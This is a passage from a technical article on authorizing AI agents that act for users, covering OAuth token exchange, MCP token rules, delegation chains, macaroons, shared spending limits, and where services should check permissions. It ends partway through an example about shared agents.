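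In WorkOS's example, a sales agent's maximum permissions are reading customer records and sending email. When the agent acts for a support representative who may only read those records, it can read them but not send email.

An autonomous version of the same agent could read records and send email no matter who started it. If the support representative could start it, he could send email through it without having that permission himself. A ceiling that is safe for delegated sessions may therefore be too high for autonomous ones. Developers can restrict delegated sessions to certain roles. Their own server requests the tokens for both kinds of agent, so it also has to control who can start an autonomous run.

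WorkOS cuts off a delegated agent when the user's session ends, and the agent can't renew its access after that. In the example configuration, a session lasts at most a day. This suits an assistant working alongside someone, but a nightly report would need an autonomous agent.

Microsoft announced a similar rule in October 2026. Its Dynamic Permissions feature gives an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task, and only while the task lasts, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026). Company-wide policies prevent the agent from obtaining authority its user lacks. WorkOS reports a design from Amazon's cloud division and the security company Keyfactor, in which the server running a tool first checks that the user, the agent and a delegation signed by the user all match.

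Entra Agent ID also limits which permissions an agent can have, regardless of its user. Microsoft doesn't allow agents to hold directory roles such as Global Administrator and User Administrator, or any custom role. It also blocks permissions such as `User.ReadWrite.All`, which gives full control of every user account, and administrators can't approve exceptions. The reasoning is that these powers are meant for human administrators who use them with care. Agents can still have some app-only access. In Microsoft's example, an agent that draws organisation charts could have permission to read everyone's profile but not to change it.

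Entra's blocks still leave agents able to hold powerful permissions. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, and Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Six of the allowed permissions were in Compass's most dangerous category, and some had much the same effect as a blocked one. Entra blocked `Application.ReadWrite.All`, for example, but allowed `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which also permits sensitive changes to applications, including adding credentials. Agents could also be Exchange administrators, and Compass found no limit on their roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, including the Owner role. The research took about two weeks, and Compass cautions that the product is changing quickly, so the counts may already be out of date.

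These blocks only set an upper limit on S. An agent with none of the blocked permissions can still run on Alice's stored connection and give Bob her access to B.

### The durability objection

*Agent authorization*, an article by the permission-software vendor AuthZed, accepts the intersection as a reasonable model but objects that it isn't durable. If an agent's permissions depend on one employee, the agent can break when that employee changes roles, leaves, or loses access in a reorganisation. AuthZed compares this with Google's early days, when employees ran critical systems on their desktop computers and things broke when those employees went on holiday.

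The failure may also be partial, which is harder to notice. If Alice had moved to another team and kept her right to read A and B but lost her right to write to B, the nightly agent would read both and then fail to save the summary.

A personal agent, such as an assistant that drafts Alice's email, should stop working when she leaves. The objection is stronger when the work belongs to the company and would need doing whoever held her job. For such work, AuthZed proposes giving the agent its own identity and making a team or manager accountable for it. Entra allows some kinds of group to be sponsors, so responsibility need not rest with one person who may also leave.

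An agent with its own identity can still be unsafe. In another article for The Hacker News, Wing Security describes shared company agents as the riskiest kind because they often have no clear owner and hold broader permissions than any single user. Microsoft's guidance on least privilege describes how an agent can end up with excess permissions. A team gives the agent a broad read-only role, its job later expands to fixing the problems it finds, and somebody adds more write access than the agent needs instead of redesigning the role.

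A lasting duty therefore needs a written purpose, a named owner and a grant that covers only that purpose. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable, putting time limits on its permissions and requiring fresh approval whenever the workflow changes materially. Entra can enforce part of this through *access packages*, which are bundles of permissions that can have an end date. The sponsor gets a warning as that date approaches and can ask for an extension, which may need new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses that access. The nightly report therefore no longer stops when Alice changes jobs, but it can still stop if nobody renews the agent's permission.

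The person renewing it needs to see everything the agent can do, which may take some investigation. Compass found that permissions an Entra agent inherits from its blueprint don't appear when an administrator lists the agent's own permissions.

The software may also not support a narrow grant. AuthZed complains that most business software offers little beyond read, write and admin, and cites a GitHub agent that its owners can't confine to certain directories. If Alice's company can't limit the agent to one file in B, it could create a fourth repository just for the report. The agent would then have read access to A and B, and could write only to the new repository, which contains nothing else to damage.

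## Carrying both identities to the service, and through chains of agents

Under delegation, the service needs reliable evidence of who the user is and which agent is acting. An authorization server that can identify both can provide this evidence in a signed token. Alice's name in the request isn't enough, because the agent could write anyone's name there.

Carrying both identities may take no extra work in the sign-in sequence described at the start, because the authorization server deals with both parties and can record them in the access token. It gets harder when a program holds a token for one service and needs to act for Alice at another, or when an agent passes work to a second agent. OAuth Token Exchange, which Jones and colleagues published as RFC 8693, is the standard for these cases.

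### Two credentials in, one token out

Suppose Alice has signed in to her company's agent application, and her agent now needs a build log from the code-hosting service. The application has a token that represents Alice, and the agent has a credential of its own. The exchange works as follows:

1. The agent authenticates to the authorization server and sends it two tokens. The *subject token* represents Alice, and the *actor token* represents the agent.
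2. The agent names the service where it will use the new token, and can list the scopes it wants.
3. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Alice. Her token can carry a field called `may_act`, which identifies a party with permission to act for her.
4. The authorization server issues a new token for the code-hosting service.
5. The agent presents the new token with its request for the log.

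The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of text made up of named fields. Decoded, Alice's might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "code-hosting",
  "exp": 1791364500,
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "read:A read:B write:B write:C",
  "act": { "sub": "build-agent" }
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What the service does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer | Rejects the token unless it trusts this authorization server and the signature is valid |
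| `aud` | The audience, or intended recipient | Rejects tokens meant for other services |
| `exp` | Expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Rejects the token after 09:15 UTC on 7 October 2026 |
| `sub` | The subject, Alice | Looks up her live rights, R |
| `scope` | The granted scope, S | Runs the scope check |
| `act` | The actor, her agent | Applies any rules for this agent and records it in the log |

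The token permits writing to C, which Alice may not do, so the rights check still has to refuse that.

A token exchange does not always produce a token that identifies both the user and the agent. Jones and colleagues say that without an actor token, delegation is impossible and the result is impersonation. Even with an actor token, the authorization server decides whether the new token identifies both parties. In the standard's opening example, a server exchanges a user's token for one it can use at a backend service. It sends no actor token, and the token it gets back identifies only the user. A team that copies this example will get working requests but no `act` field, so it should decode a real token before relying on the agent's identity.

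The standard also lets each deployment decide whether the party requesting an exchange must authenticate. If authentication isn't required, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

### Why forwarding the original token fails

Agents often reach a service through an intermediate server that offers the service as a tool. When that server receives Alice's token, the easiest thing it can do is copy the token into its own request to the code-hosting service.

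For this to work, the code-hosting service has to accept a token meant for the tool server. A service that checks the audience so loosely will probably accept tokens meant for other servers too. Anyone running one of those servers could then collect the tokens users send it and present them to the code-hosting service. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this audience confusion and considers it the most common exploit in production.

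Forwarding the token has two other drawbacks. Every server that receives it can use everything the token permits, even if that server's part of the job is small. The code-hosting service receives the same token whether the agent or the tool server sends it, so nobody can tell from the service's log which of them acted.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, forbids servers from forwarding the tokens they receive. In MCP, the *server* offers the tools and the *client*, part of the agent application, calls them. A revision dated 28 July 2026 tightens the rules on authorization. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to name the server it wants a token for in the `resource` parameter, even if the authorization server doesn't support that parameter. The server must check that each token was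 meant for it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server that calls another service needs a separate token from that service's authorization server and "MUST NOT pass through" the token it received from the client.

MCP makes authorization optional, so these rules apply only to deployments that use authorization. They cover connections over HTTP. A server that runs as a local process and exchanges text directly with the client should instead take its credentials from its environment. A tool's use of MCP is therefore no evidence that it checks anyone's permissions.

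The ban on forwarding also does not specify whose rights the second token represents. A tool server could obey the rule by calling the code-hosting service under its own identity, but this is app-only access and would make the tool server a potential confused deputy. Dissanayaka writes that the caller's authority stops at the tool server. That is right for the token, but the service that holds the data still needs Alice's identity. The tool server should therefore exchange the token it received for a new one with `alice` as the subject and itself as the actor.

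When a token's scope is too narrow, an MCP server should return a 403 code with the error `insufficient_scope` and the scopes the operation needs, so the client can ask for a wider grant. The server shouldn't use that error when Alice herself lacks the right.

### Standards still in draft

Several proposals newer than RFC 8693 cover agents or access across companies, but they are still Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. A draft is valid for at most six months unless someone renews it, and it may change or disappear.

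*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025), an IETF draft and the most direct proposal for agents, was last updated in August 2025 and expired on 26 February 2026. Its abstract describes two additions to the ordinary sign-in sequence. A `requested_actor` parameter would identify the agent when the user is asked for consent, so Alice would approve a particular agent. An `actor_token` would then authenticate that agent when it collects the access token.

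*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) is further along, since the IETF's OAuth working group has adopted the draft. Version 03 is dated 22 April 2026. It covers the case where Alice's agent application and the code-hosting service belong to different companies but both rely on her employer's identity provider, the system that signs her in. The application gives the identity provider evidence of her sign-in and gets back a signed statement of who she is. The application then presents this statement to the code-hosting service's authorization server, which already trusts the identity provider, and receives an access token. The pattern's informal name, according to the draft's IETF page, is Cross-App Access.

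The draft *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) proposes combining identity across companies, evidence of the user's consent, and delegation through several agents. Its five listed contributors include Parecki and people from Alibaba and Cisco. For now, the finished standard for putting both identities in one token is RFC 8693, and teams that use it have to settle the details it leaves open.

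### When the token identifies the wrong person

A signed token is only as reliable as the step that chooses which user it names. In 2025, ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for internal requests, had a flaw in that step. According to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, someone who had not signed in could impersonate a legitimate user and take unauthorized actions. The flaw affected ServiceNow's AI agents and the interface to its virtual agent, and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The security company AppOmni found it in October, and on 30 October ServiceNow fixed most of the instances it hosts. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before then.

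The double check can't detect when a request is attributed to the wrong user, and that risk is greatest where one system links a person to an account in another. Suppose a chat assistant links a conversation to Alice's account whenever the email address matches. Anyone she has emailed knows her address, so a match doesn't prove that she is in the conversation. The assistant should require the person to sign in to the account before linking it.

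Signing in doesn't protect a user if the resulting authorization goes to the wrong place. In *Back to the Future*, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2025, Luo, Wang and colleagues described flaws in services that manage OAuth tokens for many agents. Developers use these shared *token managers* so that each agent doesn't have to store and renew a token for every user of every tool. The agent keeps only a connection ID, which isn't secret. The token manager's record for that ID links one tool, one agent and one user to the token.

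In ordinary OAuth, the same application starts and finishes a sign-in. It creates a random value tied to Alice's browser session. When a browser returns with the authorization code, the application checks that the value belongs to that browser's session. If Bob's browser returns the value made for Alice, the application stops the sign-in.

With a token manager, the agent starts the sign-in and the token manager finishes it. The token manager ties the random value to a connection, but only the agent can identify the browser's user. If neither checks that the connection belongs to that user, one person can complete a sign-in that another started, and the token ends up in the wrong connection. OAuth's standards don't cover this division of work, so vendors have designed their own schemes. Luo and colleagues found several that let a malicious user take over an account linked by another user of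 the same agent, without the victim's explicit consent. They found similar mix-ups between agents and between tools on one platform.

To prevent the mix-up between users, the system has to confirm that the same person started and finished the sign-in before the connection becomes usable. The agent's code then has to pick the right connection each time. In the designs that Luo and colleagues describe, the agent calls the token manager with a connection ID and a key that identifies the agent, not the user. If the agent supplies Bob's connection ID while working for Alice, the token manager may be unable to detect the error. The connection ID, like Alice's name, should therefore come from her signed-in session and never from the conversation.

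### Permissions through a chain

An agent may hand part of its work to another agent, which may do the same. If the agents in the chain have granted scopes S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ, the effective permission becomes

R ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

An action must be within the user's current rights and the scope of every agent in the chain, so adding an agent can restrict the permitted actions but not expand them.

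The software company Red Hat built a demonstration of this in which departments stand for permissions. A user named Alice belongs to Engineering and Finance. She sends a request to an agent called summarizer-tech, which calls another agent, reviewer-ops, for a second opinion.

| Party | Own permissions | Effective permission so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Engineering, Finance | Engineering, Finance |
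| summarizer-tech | Finance, Engineering | Engineering, Finance |
| reviewer-ops | Engineering, Admin | Engineering |

Handing the task to summarizer-tech doesn't reduce access, because its scope matches Alice's departments. Reviewer-ops can't read Finance documents for her because its scope excludes Finance, and it can't use its Admin scope on her behalf because she has no Admin access. It can therefore read the engineering roadmap for her but not the quarterly financial report.

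A service that checked only Alice and reviewer-ops would also get Engineering as the result, so this chain is a poor test of whether the service considers every agent. Reversing the two agents makes a better test. Suppose Alice asks reviewer-ops, which then asks summarizer-tech for a summary of the financial report. The full intersection is still Engineering, so the service should refuse. But Alice and summarizer-tech both belong to Finance, so a service that checks only those two hands over the report. The summary then goes back to reviewer-ops, which has no grant for Finance.

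### Earlier agents in the "act" field

RFC 8693 can record a chain by placing one `act` inside another. If reviewer-ops passes Alice's request to summarizer-tech, the relevant part of the token looks like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summarizer-tech",
    "act": { "sub": "reviewer-ops" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` contains the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it. Jones and colleagues say that a service deciding on access must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and that earlier actors are "informational only". A service that follows the standard may log reviewer-ops, but it must not refuse the request because reviewer-ops lacks Finance.

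Every hop's limit therefore has to be in the top-level `scope` before the token reaches the service. The authorization server can put it there at each exchange:

1. Reviewer-ops gets a token for Alice with the scope Engineering and Admin, which is S₁.
2. When summarizer-tech asks to exchange that token, the authorization server compares the token's scope with summarizer-tech's own grant, Finance and Engineering. It issues a token with only what they share, Engineering.
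3. The service compares Engineering with Alice's live rights and refuses the request for the financial report.

In this arrangement the service never needs to evaluate the inner actors. But RFC 8693 lets the authorization server narrow the scope at an exchange without requiring it to, so a server that issued each agent's full grant would comply and still let the report through. Whoever runs the authorization server has to configure the narrowing and check that it happens.

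Red Hat took the other route, in which the policy engine evaluates every actor in the chain at the time of the request. This gives the right answer in both orders, but it departs from the rule about earlier actors. The demonstration's tokens also reverse the standard's layout, even though Red Hat says that it follows the standard's pattern. They put the latest agent in `sub` and Alice in the innermost `act`:

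```json
{
  "sub": "reviewer-ops",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summarizer-tech",
    "act": { "sub": "alice", "departments": ["engineering", "finance"] }
  }
}
```

This order works with Red Hat's policy engine, which expects it. A service that follows the standard would take reviewer-ops for the user and summarizer-tech for the current actor. It would leave Alice's rights out of the decision because she looks like an earlier actor. A service that used the list of her departments instead of its own records would also be checking the rights she had when the token was issued, rather than the ones she has now.

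Evaluating every actor also requires a complete list. The authorization server signs the token, so an agent can't edit the chain, but one of the authorization servers involved might leave out an earlier actor when it issues a new token. In an April 2026 draft, Prasad and colleagues point out that RFC 8693 doesn't define how to preserve and validate a delegation path across exchanges. Their current version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), offers six ways to do so, which differ in how much of the chain the service sees. That draft expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft that expires on 1 November, proposes rules for using `act` consistently across several kinds of token.

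The chain rule has a drawback when an agent only plans work and hands each task to a specialist. Under the formula, a payments agent can pay an invoice only if the planner's scope includes payments, although the planner never makes one. Planners therefore tend to collect every permission that any specialist might need. Alice could instead delegate directly to the payments agent, which leaves the planner out of that chain. The planner can still prepare the payment, but Alice has to authorise the payments agent herself.

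### Tokens that holders can only narrow

Token exchange needs a call to the authorization server at each hop. Some tokens instead let the holder add restrictions without contacting any server, and later holders can't remove them. The best-known kind is the *macaroon*.

A macaroon relies on a keyed function, HMAC, which combines a secret key and some text into a short tag. Someone who has the tag can't work back to the key. The service has a secret key K and issues a token with an identifier and the tag

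t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

When reviewer-ops wants to pass the token on for engineering work only, it adds the text "Engineering only" and uses the old tag as the key for a new one:

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "Engineering only")

It then gives summarizer-tech the identifier, the restriction and t₁, but not t₀. The service knows K, so it can recompute both tags and check t₁. To remove the restriction, summarizer-tech would need t₀, which it can't calculate from t₁. Summarizer-tech can add its own restrictions in the same way.

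This lets the service enforce the restrictions from every hop without evaluating the earlier agents. But the guarantee is weaker than the chain formula's, because each holder chooses whether to add a restriction. If reviewer-ops passes on its original token unchanged, summarizer-tech can use Admin, which its own grant doesn't include. A chain of macaroons stays within S₁, but S₂ has no effect unless somebody adds it as a restriction or the service checks it separately. In a token exchange, the authorization server can apply S₂ regardless of what reviewer-ops does.

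A macaroon doesn't check Alice's current rights either, so it has to identify her, and the service still has to look up her rights. The macaroon doesn't have to identify the agents that added the restrictions, which is a problem if the company wants them in its log.

Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with automatic selection of the permissions a task needs. They observe that this selection may depend on a model, and that the cryptography only prevents later agents from expanding it. If the model picks too broad a scope at the start, the macaroon will preserve it.

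### Limits that several agents share

Sub-agents can together exceed a limit even if none of their tokens grants more than the parent agent's token. Suppose Alice allows her purchasing agent to buy one laptop. To compare suppliers, it starts two sub-agents and gives each permission to make one purchase. Neither has more permission than the purchasing agent, but each finds a good offer and buys a laptop, so Alice ends up with two.

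Both purchases pass every check described so far, because S and R are sets of permitted actions and don't record how often each action has been used. "Buy one laptop" is in each sub-agent's scope, and the intersection with Alice's rights is the same both times. Spending limits fail in the same way, since two sub-agents with a limit of $1,000 each can spend a total of $2,000 against a $1,000 budget.

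To enforce the total, all the agents working under Alice's approval have to share one counter. The component that carries out purchases checks the counter and reserves one purchase before placing the order. The check and the reservation have to be a single step, because otherwise two requests that arrive together can both pass the check when only one purchase is left. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks a session's history and budget so that it can reject forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee also assumes that the system makes these decisions one at a time.

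The counter also has to recognise that both sub-agents are using the same approval. RFC 8693 doesn't provide for this, because it describes a token exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the old token to the new one. The authorization server could copy an identifier for Alice's approval into every token that descends from it, for the counter to use. Each purchase also needs an identifier, so that if the supplier's confirmation is lost and a sub-agent tries again, the retry counts as the same purchase and doesn't produce a second laptop.

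The purchasing agent could do without the counter by giving only one sub-agent permission to buy. But tokens are easy to copy, and if the agent gives both sub-agents the same permission by mistake, no one can detect the mistake from the tokens alone.

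## Writing the check and choosing where it runs

Once a token identifies Alice and her agent, the service can look up Alice's rights. Before it can check any permissions, it must also work out what the request would do and to which objects. Services don't store S and R in the same form, so they can't compute S ∩ R with one line of code that intersects two lists.

### Scopes name operations, rights name objects

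Suppose the agent's token contains the code-hosting service's broad `repo:write` scope, and Alice's rights are records such as "alice, writer, repository A". The scope names an operation, while each record connects a person to an object, so a literal intersection of the two is empty and the agent can't do anything.

A developer who runs into this may convert Alice's rights into scope names. Because she can write to A and B, her list gets `repo:write`. The lists then match, so the check passes and the agent can write to C, which Alice can only read. The conversion dropped the repository names, the only thing that distinguished B from C.

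GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* explains that scopes limit a token's access and grant no permissions beyond those the user already has, so the service still has to check the user's rights to the particular object.

Some scopes specify which objects they cover. Microsoft builds its Graph permission names from a resource, an operation and an optional constraint, such as `All`, `Shared` or `OwnedBy`. Without a constraint, the permission defaults to data that the signed-in user owns. Even the scope check may then need the object's record, because a permission's name doesn't show who owns a file.

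Microsoft used to have no scope for writing to one particular list in SharePoint or OneDrive, but it now offers *Selected* scopes for this. When an administrator consents to `Lists.SelectedOperations.Selected`, the app at first gets no access. Someone then has to give it a role, such as `read` or `write`, on a specific list, and the service stores the app, the list and the role together. For a delegated request, the service works out the app's permissions and the user's permissions separately and then intersects them. In this design, S is partly in the token and partly in the service's records, and removing either part ends the app's access.

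### The check in pseudocode

For a request made on a user's behalf, the check can be quite short:

```
function handle(request):
    token = validate(request.token)      # signature, issuer, audience, expiry
    user  = token.sub
    agent = token.act.sub
    if user or agent is missing: refuse

    actions = resolve(request)           # every (operation, object ID) involved
    if actions is empty or unknown: refuse

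    for (operation, object) in actions:
        if scope_allows(token, operation, object) is not YES: refuse
        if user_may(user, operation, object) is not YES: refuse

    perform(actions)                     # the resolved actions, not the original text
```

Here `refuse` ends the function. Each test returns YES, NO or UNKNOWN, and the request continues only if both return YES. If the permission database times out or the token contains a scope that the service doesn't recognise, the result is UNKNOWN and the agent gets a refusal.

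App-only requests need a separate function. If `handle` treated any request without a user as app-only, a bug that dropped Alice's name would switch off the rights check.

Most of the difficulty is in `resolve`. Copying a file from repository A to B requires reading A and writing to B. Moving the file also requires writing to A, because the service has to delete the original. With Alice's original rights and token, the copy succeeds and the move fails, since her agent has no grant to write to A. A check that covered only the destination would allow both.

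Zhou and Zhang describe a system called AC4A in which each application supplies functions that take a call's operation and arguments and work out which permissions the call needs. Someone has to keep these functions up to date. A tool may start forwarding data to an outside company while keeping the same name and arguments, and the old function would still match the call but not account for the disclosure.

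The function also turns names into identifiers, so that both tests and the action apply to the same object. This matters when a file can be reached by several paths. In Microsoft's Graph interface, a program can reach a file through a drive or a site's list, and the Selected scopes apply to the file whichever path the program uses. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* covers names that don't resolve. A model planning a task may refer to "the design channel", while the permission records need the channel's ID. If the lookup fails, Auth0 recommends refusing and asking the user to be more specific, because granting access to every channel would defeat the purpose of the check.

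### Wildcards and empty lists

A wildcard such as `*` usually means "all", but a text comparison doesn't match it to specific names. If the token permits writing to `*` and Alice may write to B, the two lists share no entry, so the agent can't write to B. Developers notice this quickly because a write that should work fails.

Empty lists are more dangerous because they can grant too much access rather than too little. In Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, a permission rule can include a list of the resource names it covers. If the list is empty, the rule covers everything. This is harmless when an administrator who knows the convention writes the rule by hand, but not when a program calculates the list. Suppose the token permits writing only to repository C, and Alice may write only to A and B. The program correctly calculates an empty list of shared repositories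 and puts it into a rule of this kind, and the agent can now write to all three.

A fetched list of everything Alice is allowed to do may also be incomplete. Kubernetes includes a warning about this with *ResourceRule*, the format in which it returns a person's allowed actions. An intersection based on an incomplete list could refuse requests that Alice is entitled to make. It is safer to ask about one operation on one object, as `user_may` does. But according to Red Hat's *Chapter 9. Authorization APIs*, an empty namespace (a named section of the system) means "all" in some access queries. A developer who leaves out the name in one of those queries asks about every namespace instead of one.

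Enginsight's *CVE-2026-56216* describes a flaw in Capgo, a service for updating mobile apps. Someone with an API key limited to certain apps could create a new key, set its limits to an empty list, and get access across the whole organisation. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

A missing field can have the same effect. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54560* (2026), the file-storage program Cloudreve issued OAuth tokens without the field identifying the client application, which the server needed to load a token's scopes. The server skipped scope checks when no scopes were loaded, as in ordinary login sessions, so tokens with limited scopes bypassed the checks.

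A service can avoid these faults by storing each limit as one of three explicit values, "none", "all" or "only these", and treating a missing value as an error. `scope_allows` can then interpret "all" as a test that every object passes.

### Bulk requests

Suppose Alice asks her agent to update the licence notice in all three repositories. The agent sends one request, for which `resolve` has to return three writes, and only the write to B passes both checks. The service can refuse the whole request, or it can update B and report the other two writes as refused. The pseudocode refuses the whole request, which is easier to reason about when a half-finished change would cause trouble.

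For searches and listings, filtering works better than rejecting the whole request. The service applies both checks to each result and returns only those that pass, so one forbidden file among ten thousand doesn't block the rest.

Checking only the folder that contains the files is unreliable, because permissions can differ inside it. In SharePoint, for example, giving an app a role on one file stops that file from inheriting its folder's permissions. A request may also select objects by a rule, such as "delete every log older than 30 days". If the service checks the matching files and then runs the rule again to delete them, the second run may match files it never checked. The service should keep the list of IDs from the first run and delete only those files.

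Some requests cover many objects without naming any. NocoDB, which presents databases as spreadsheets, let users limit an OAuth token to one database, or "base". According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42634*, endpoints that worked on a whole organisation didn't record a base for the request, so the limit had no effect there. NocoDB's access-control code also never checked the token's scope, so a token restricted to MCP tools had all its user's permissions everywhere.

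### Intersections that leave out the user's rights

A scheme can intersect several sets and still omit R. ATH Protocol, a proposed method for connecting agents to services, has the following rule in ATH Protocol's *Scope Intersection*:

effective scope = agent-approved ∩ user-consented ∩ requested

In ATH Protocol, the service's operator approves scopes for an agent, the user consents to a set of scopes, and the agent requests those it needs for the task. The token permits only the scopes that are in all three sets. In the protocol's mail example, the operator has approved reading and sending, the user has consented to reading, sending and deleting, and the agent requests only reading, so the token permits only reading. If no scope is in all three sets, the server correctly returns an error and issues no token.

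These three limits are useful, but they concern only what somebody approved or requested. Together they produce the effective scope, S. If Alice consents to `repo:write`, the operator has approved it, and the agent requests it, S includes `repo:write` even though Alice isn't allowed to write to C.

ATH Protocol's *Basic Handshake Flow Specification* defines the user as the owner of the resources, with the final say over access. This is nearly true of a personal mailbox, so Alice's consent can substitute for a check of her rights. But she is only one of many users of her company's repositories, and her consent doesn't show what her employer lets her do there.

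Whether this causes harm depends on what happens after the intersection. In ATH's gateway mode, an intermediary checks the agent's token and forwards the request using a stored OAuth token. If that stored token identifies Alice, the service behind the gateway can still look up her rights. In native mode, the service handles ATH tokens itself and has to add the rights check.

More precise tokens don't solve this by themselves. In *AgentCap* (2026), each token covers one agent, one action and one resource, which avoids the problem with broad scopes. A gateway also checks whether the token has been revoked or has used up its budget of calls. But none of the token's thirteen fields identifies a human user, so a service would have to find the user some other way, perhaps through the session identifier, before looking up R.

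### Where to run the check

A company can enforce permissions in the agent's software, in a gateway that carries the agent's network traffic, in the server that offers a tool, or in the service that holds the data. These places differ in which requests pass through them and what information they have about the objects requested.

| Enforcement point | Requests it can check | What it knows about objects |
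|---|---|---|
| Agent's framework | Tool calls made through the framework, but not requests from a script the agent runs | The names and arguments chosen by the model |
| Gateway | Traffic routed through it, but not direct connections | Web addresses and message contents, which it has to match to objects |
| Tool server | Calls to its own tools | The objects its tools handle, though not always the user's rights over them |
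| Service | Every request that reaches its data, including from a browser or command line | Its own records of objects, owners and current rights |

The service is the best place for the double check because it has the records and all requests for its data pass through it. It can also make the check part of the write itself. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes that the service authorise the exact change at the moment it becomes final. In one of the paper's experiments, agents prepared twelve production changes, and their approval was revoked before the changes were applied. A service that checked only whether the resource's version had changed applied all twelve. A layer outside the service can't prevent this alone, because approval may be revoked after it forwards the request.

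But the service doesn't receive Alice's request, which was only to fix a typo in one file, whereas the framework may. The outer layers are therefore good places for task-specific limits, provided those limits can only narrow access.

Those limits have to reach whatever component enforces them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one named recipient. The system records both restrictions correctly, then issues a credential that permits sending mail. Because the credential is valid, the mail service would also accept a different message to somebody else. Either the gateway has to check the recipient before forwarding the request, or the service has to receive the restriction along with the credential.

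Many companies buy the service from a vendor and can't change it. If the service accepts delegated tokens, the company can rely on the service's own rights check after testing that it works. If the service accepts only one shared account for all users, the tool server may be the last component that receives Alice's identity with the request. The tool server then has to look up her rights in the service before using the shared account. The agent must not have any other credential for the service, because it could use one to bypass the tool server.

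### Putting agents in the permission graph

In *Overlaying Governance*, Amjad Ibrahim and Yong Li of Huawei add agents to the permission records that a service already keeps for people. They use *relationship-based access control*, which stores permissions as links in a graph. One link might make Alice a viewer of repository B, and another might place B inside a larger project. To decide whether someone may view B, a permission engine checks whether the links between that person and B grant view access. Google's Zanzibar works this way, and Ibrahim and Li build on OpenFGA, an open-source engine based on it.

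They add agents, sessions and scopes to the graph. A session is a running instance of an agent. A scope, in this paper, is a part of the organisation such as a department or project, and has nothing to do with the strings in an OAuth token. Applied to Alice's agent and repository B, the model needs five links:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alice delegatee build-agent` | Alice has delegated to the agent, perhaps for an hour |
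| `session1 actor build-agent` | The agent is running in session 1 |
| `engineering holder session1` | Session 1 belongs to the engineering department |
| `B in_scope engineering` | So does repository B |
| `B viewer alice` | Alice may view B |

From these links the engine derives two sets of agents. One contains every agent with an active session in B's department, or in a larger unit that includes it. For the other, the engine starts with the people who may view B and follows their delegations, including any that agents have passed on to other agents. The rule is

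agents that may view B = agents in B's scope ∩ agents with delegation from a viewer of B

If an administrator removes Alice's right to view B, her delegation no longer gives the agent access to B, and the agent fails the next check unless another viewer of B has also delegated to it. Nobody has to find and cancel a token. Delegations can also carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a permitted region.

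The existing rules for people stay in place, and the new rule is an alternative that only agents can satisfy. Ibrahim and Li prove that adding it doesn't change any person's access. They also prove a soundness theorem about agents. If an agent *a* has permission *r* on an object *o*, there exists a human *u* such that:

1. *u* has permission *r* on *o* under the original rules.
2. A chain of currently valid delegations leads from *u* to *a*.
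3. *a* has an active session in a scope that covers *o*.

The proof relies on agents being a new type of entity. An agent therefore can't satisfy the rules written for people, so its permission must come from the intersection of the two sets. Membership in one set implies the session in condition 3, and membership in the other implies the human and the delegations in conditions 1 and 2.

The proof covers the published rules. A deployment also has to meet the proof's conditions, such as keeping agents and people as separate types, and send every request through the engine.

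To measure how agents affect the time a permission check takes, Ibrahim and Li generated artificial permission records modelled on Google Drive and Slack. They ran 1,000 operations on each set of records, with and without agents, on a computer with a laptop processor and 16 GB of memory. The largest test had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relations. The table gives check times as a multiple of the time without agents.

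| Test | Relations, with agents | Median check time | Mean check time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Drive test | 150 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Second-largest Drive test | 131,500 | 1.32 | 2.16 |
| Largest Drive test | 786,300 | 1.30 | 2.20 |
| Smallest Slack test | 120 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Largest Slack test | 386,700 | 1.22 | 2.16 |

Across all thirteen tests, the median time ranged from 1.00 to 1.32 times the baseline and stayed under 7 milliseconds. The mean reached 2.20 times the baseline because a minority of checks became much slower. The median is a fair guide to the delay for a single request, but the total delay for a search that checks thousands of files depends on the mean.

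The two tests are not quite equivalent, because a fifth of the operations in the agent test were writes that added new delegations and sessions, whereas the baseline ran only checks. The agent test deliberately included writes because real agents come and go, but its figures therefore combine the overhead of a larger graph with the overhead of updating it. The tests measured speed and memory but not resistance to attack. Ibrahim and Li checked a small number of decisions by hand for correctness.

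### Some delegator, or the right one?

The theorem's wording, "there exists a human," requires that someone with the right delegated to the agent, but that person need not be the one the agent is working for.

Suppose Alice and Bob share an agent and have both delegated access to it. Bob works in support and may read a folder of customer complaints, but Alice may not. The folder belongs to the support department, where the agent has an active session that Bob started. Alice now asks the agent to summarise the complaints.

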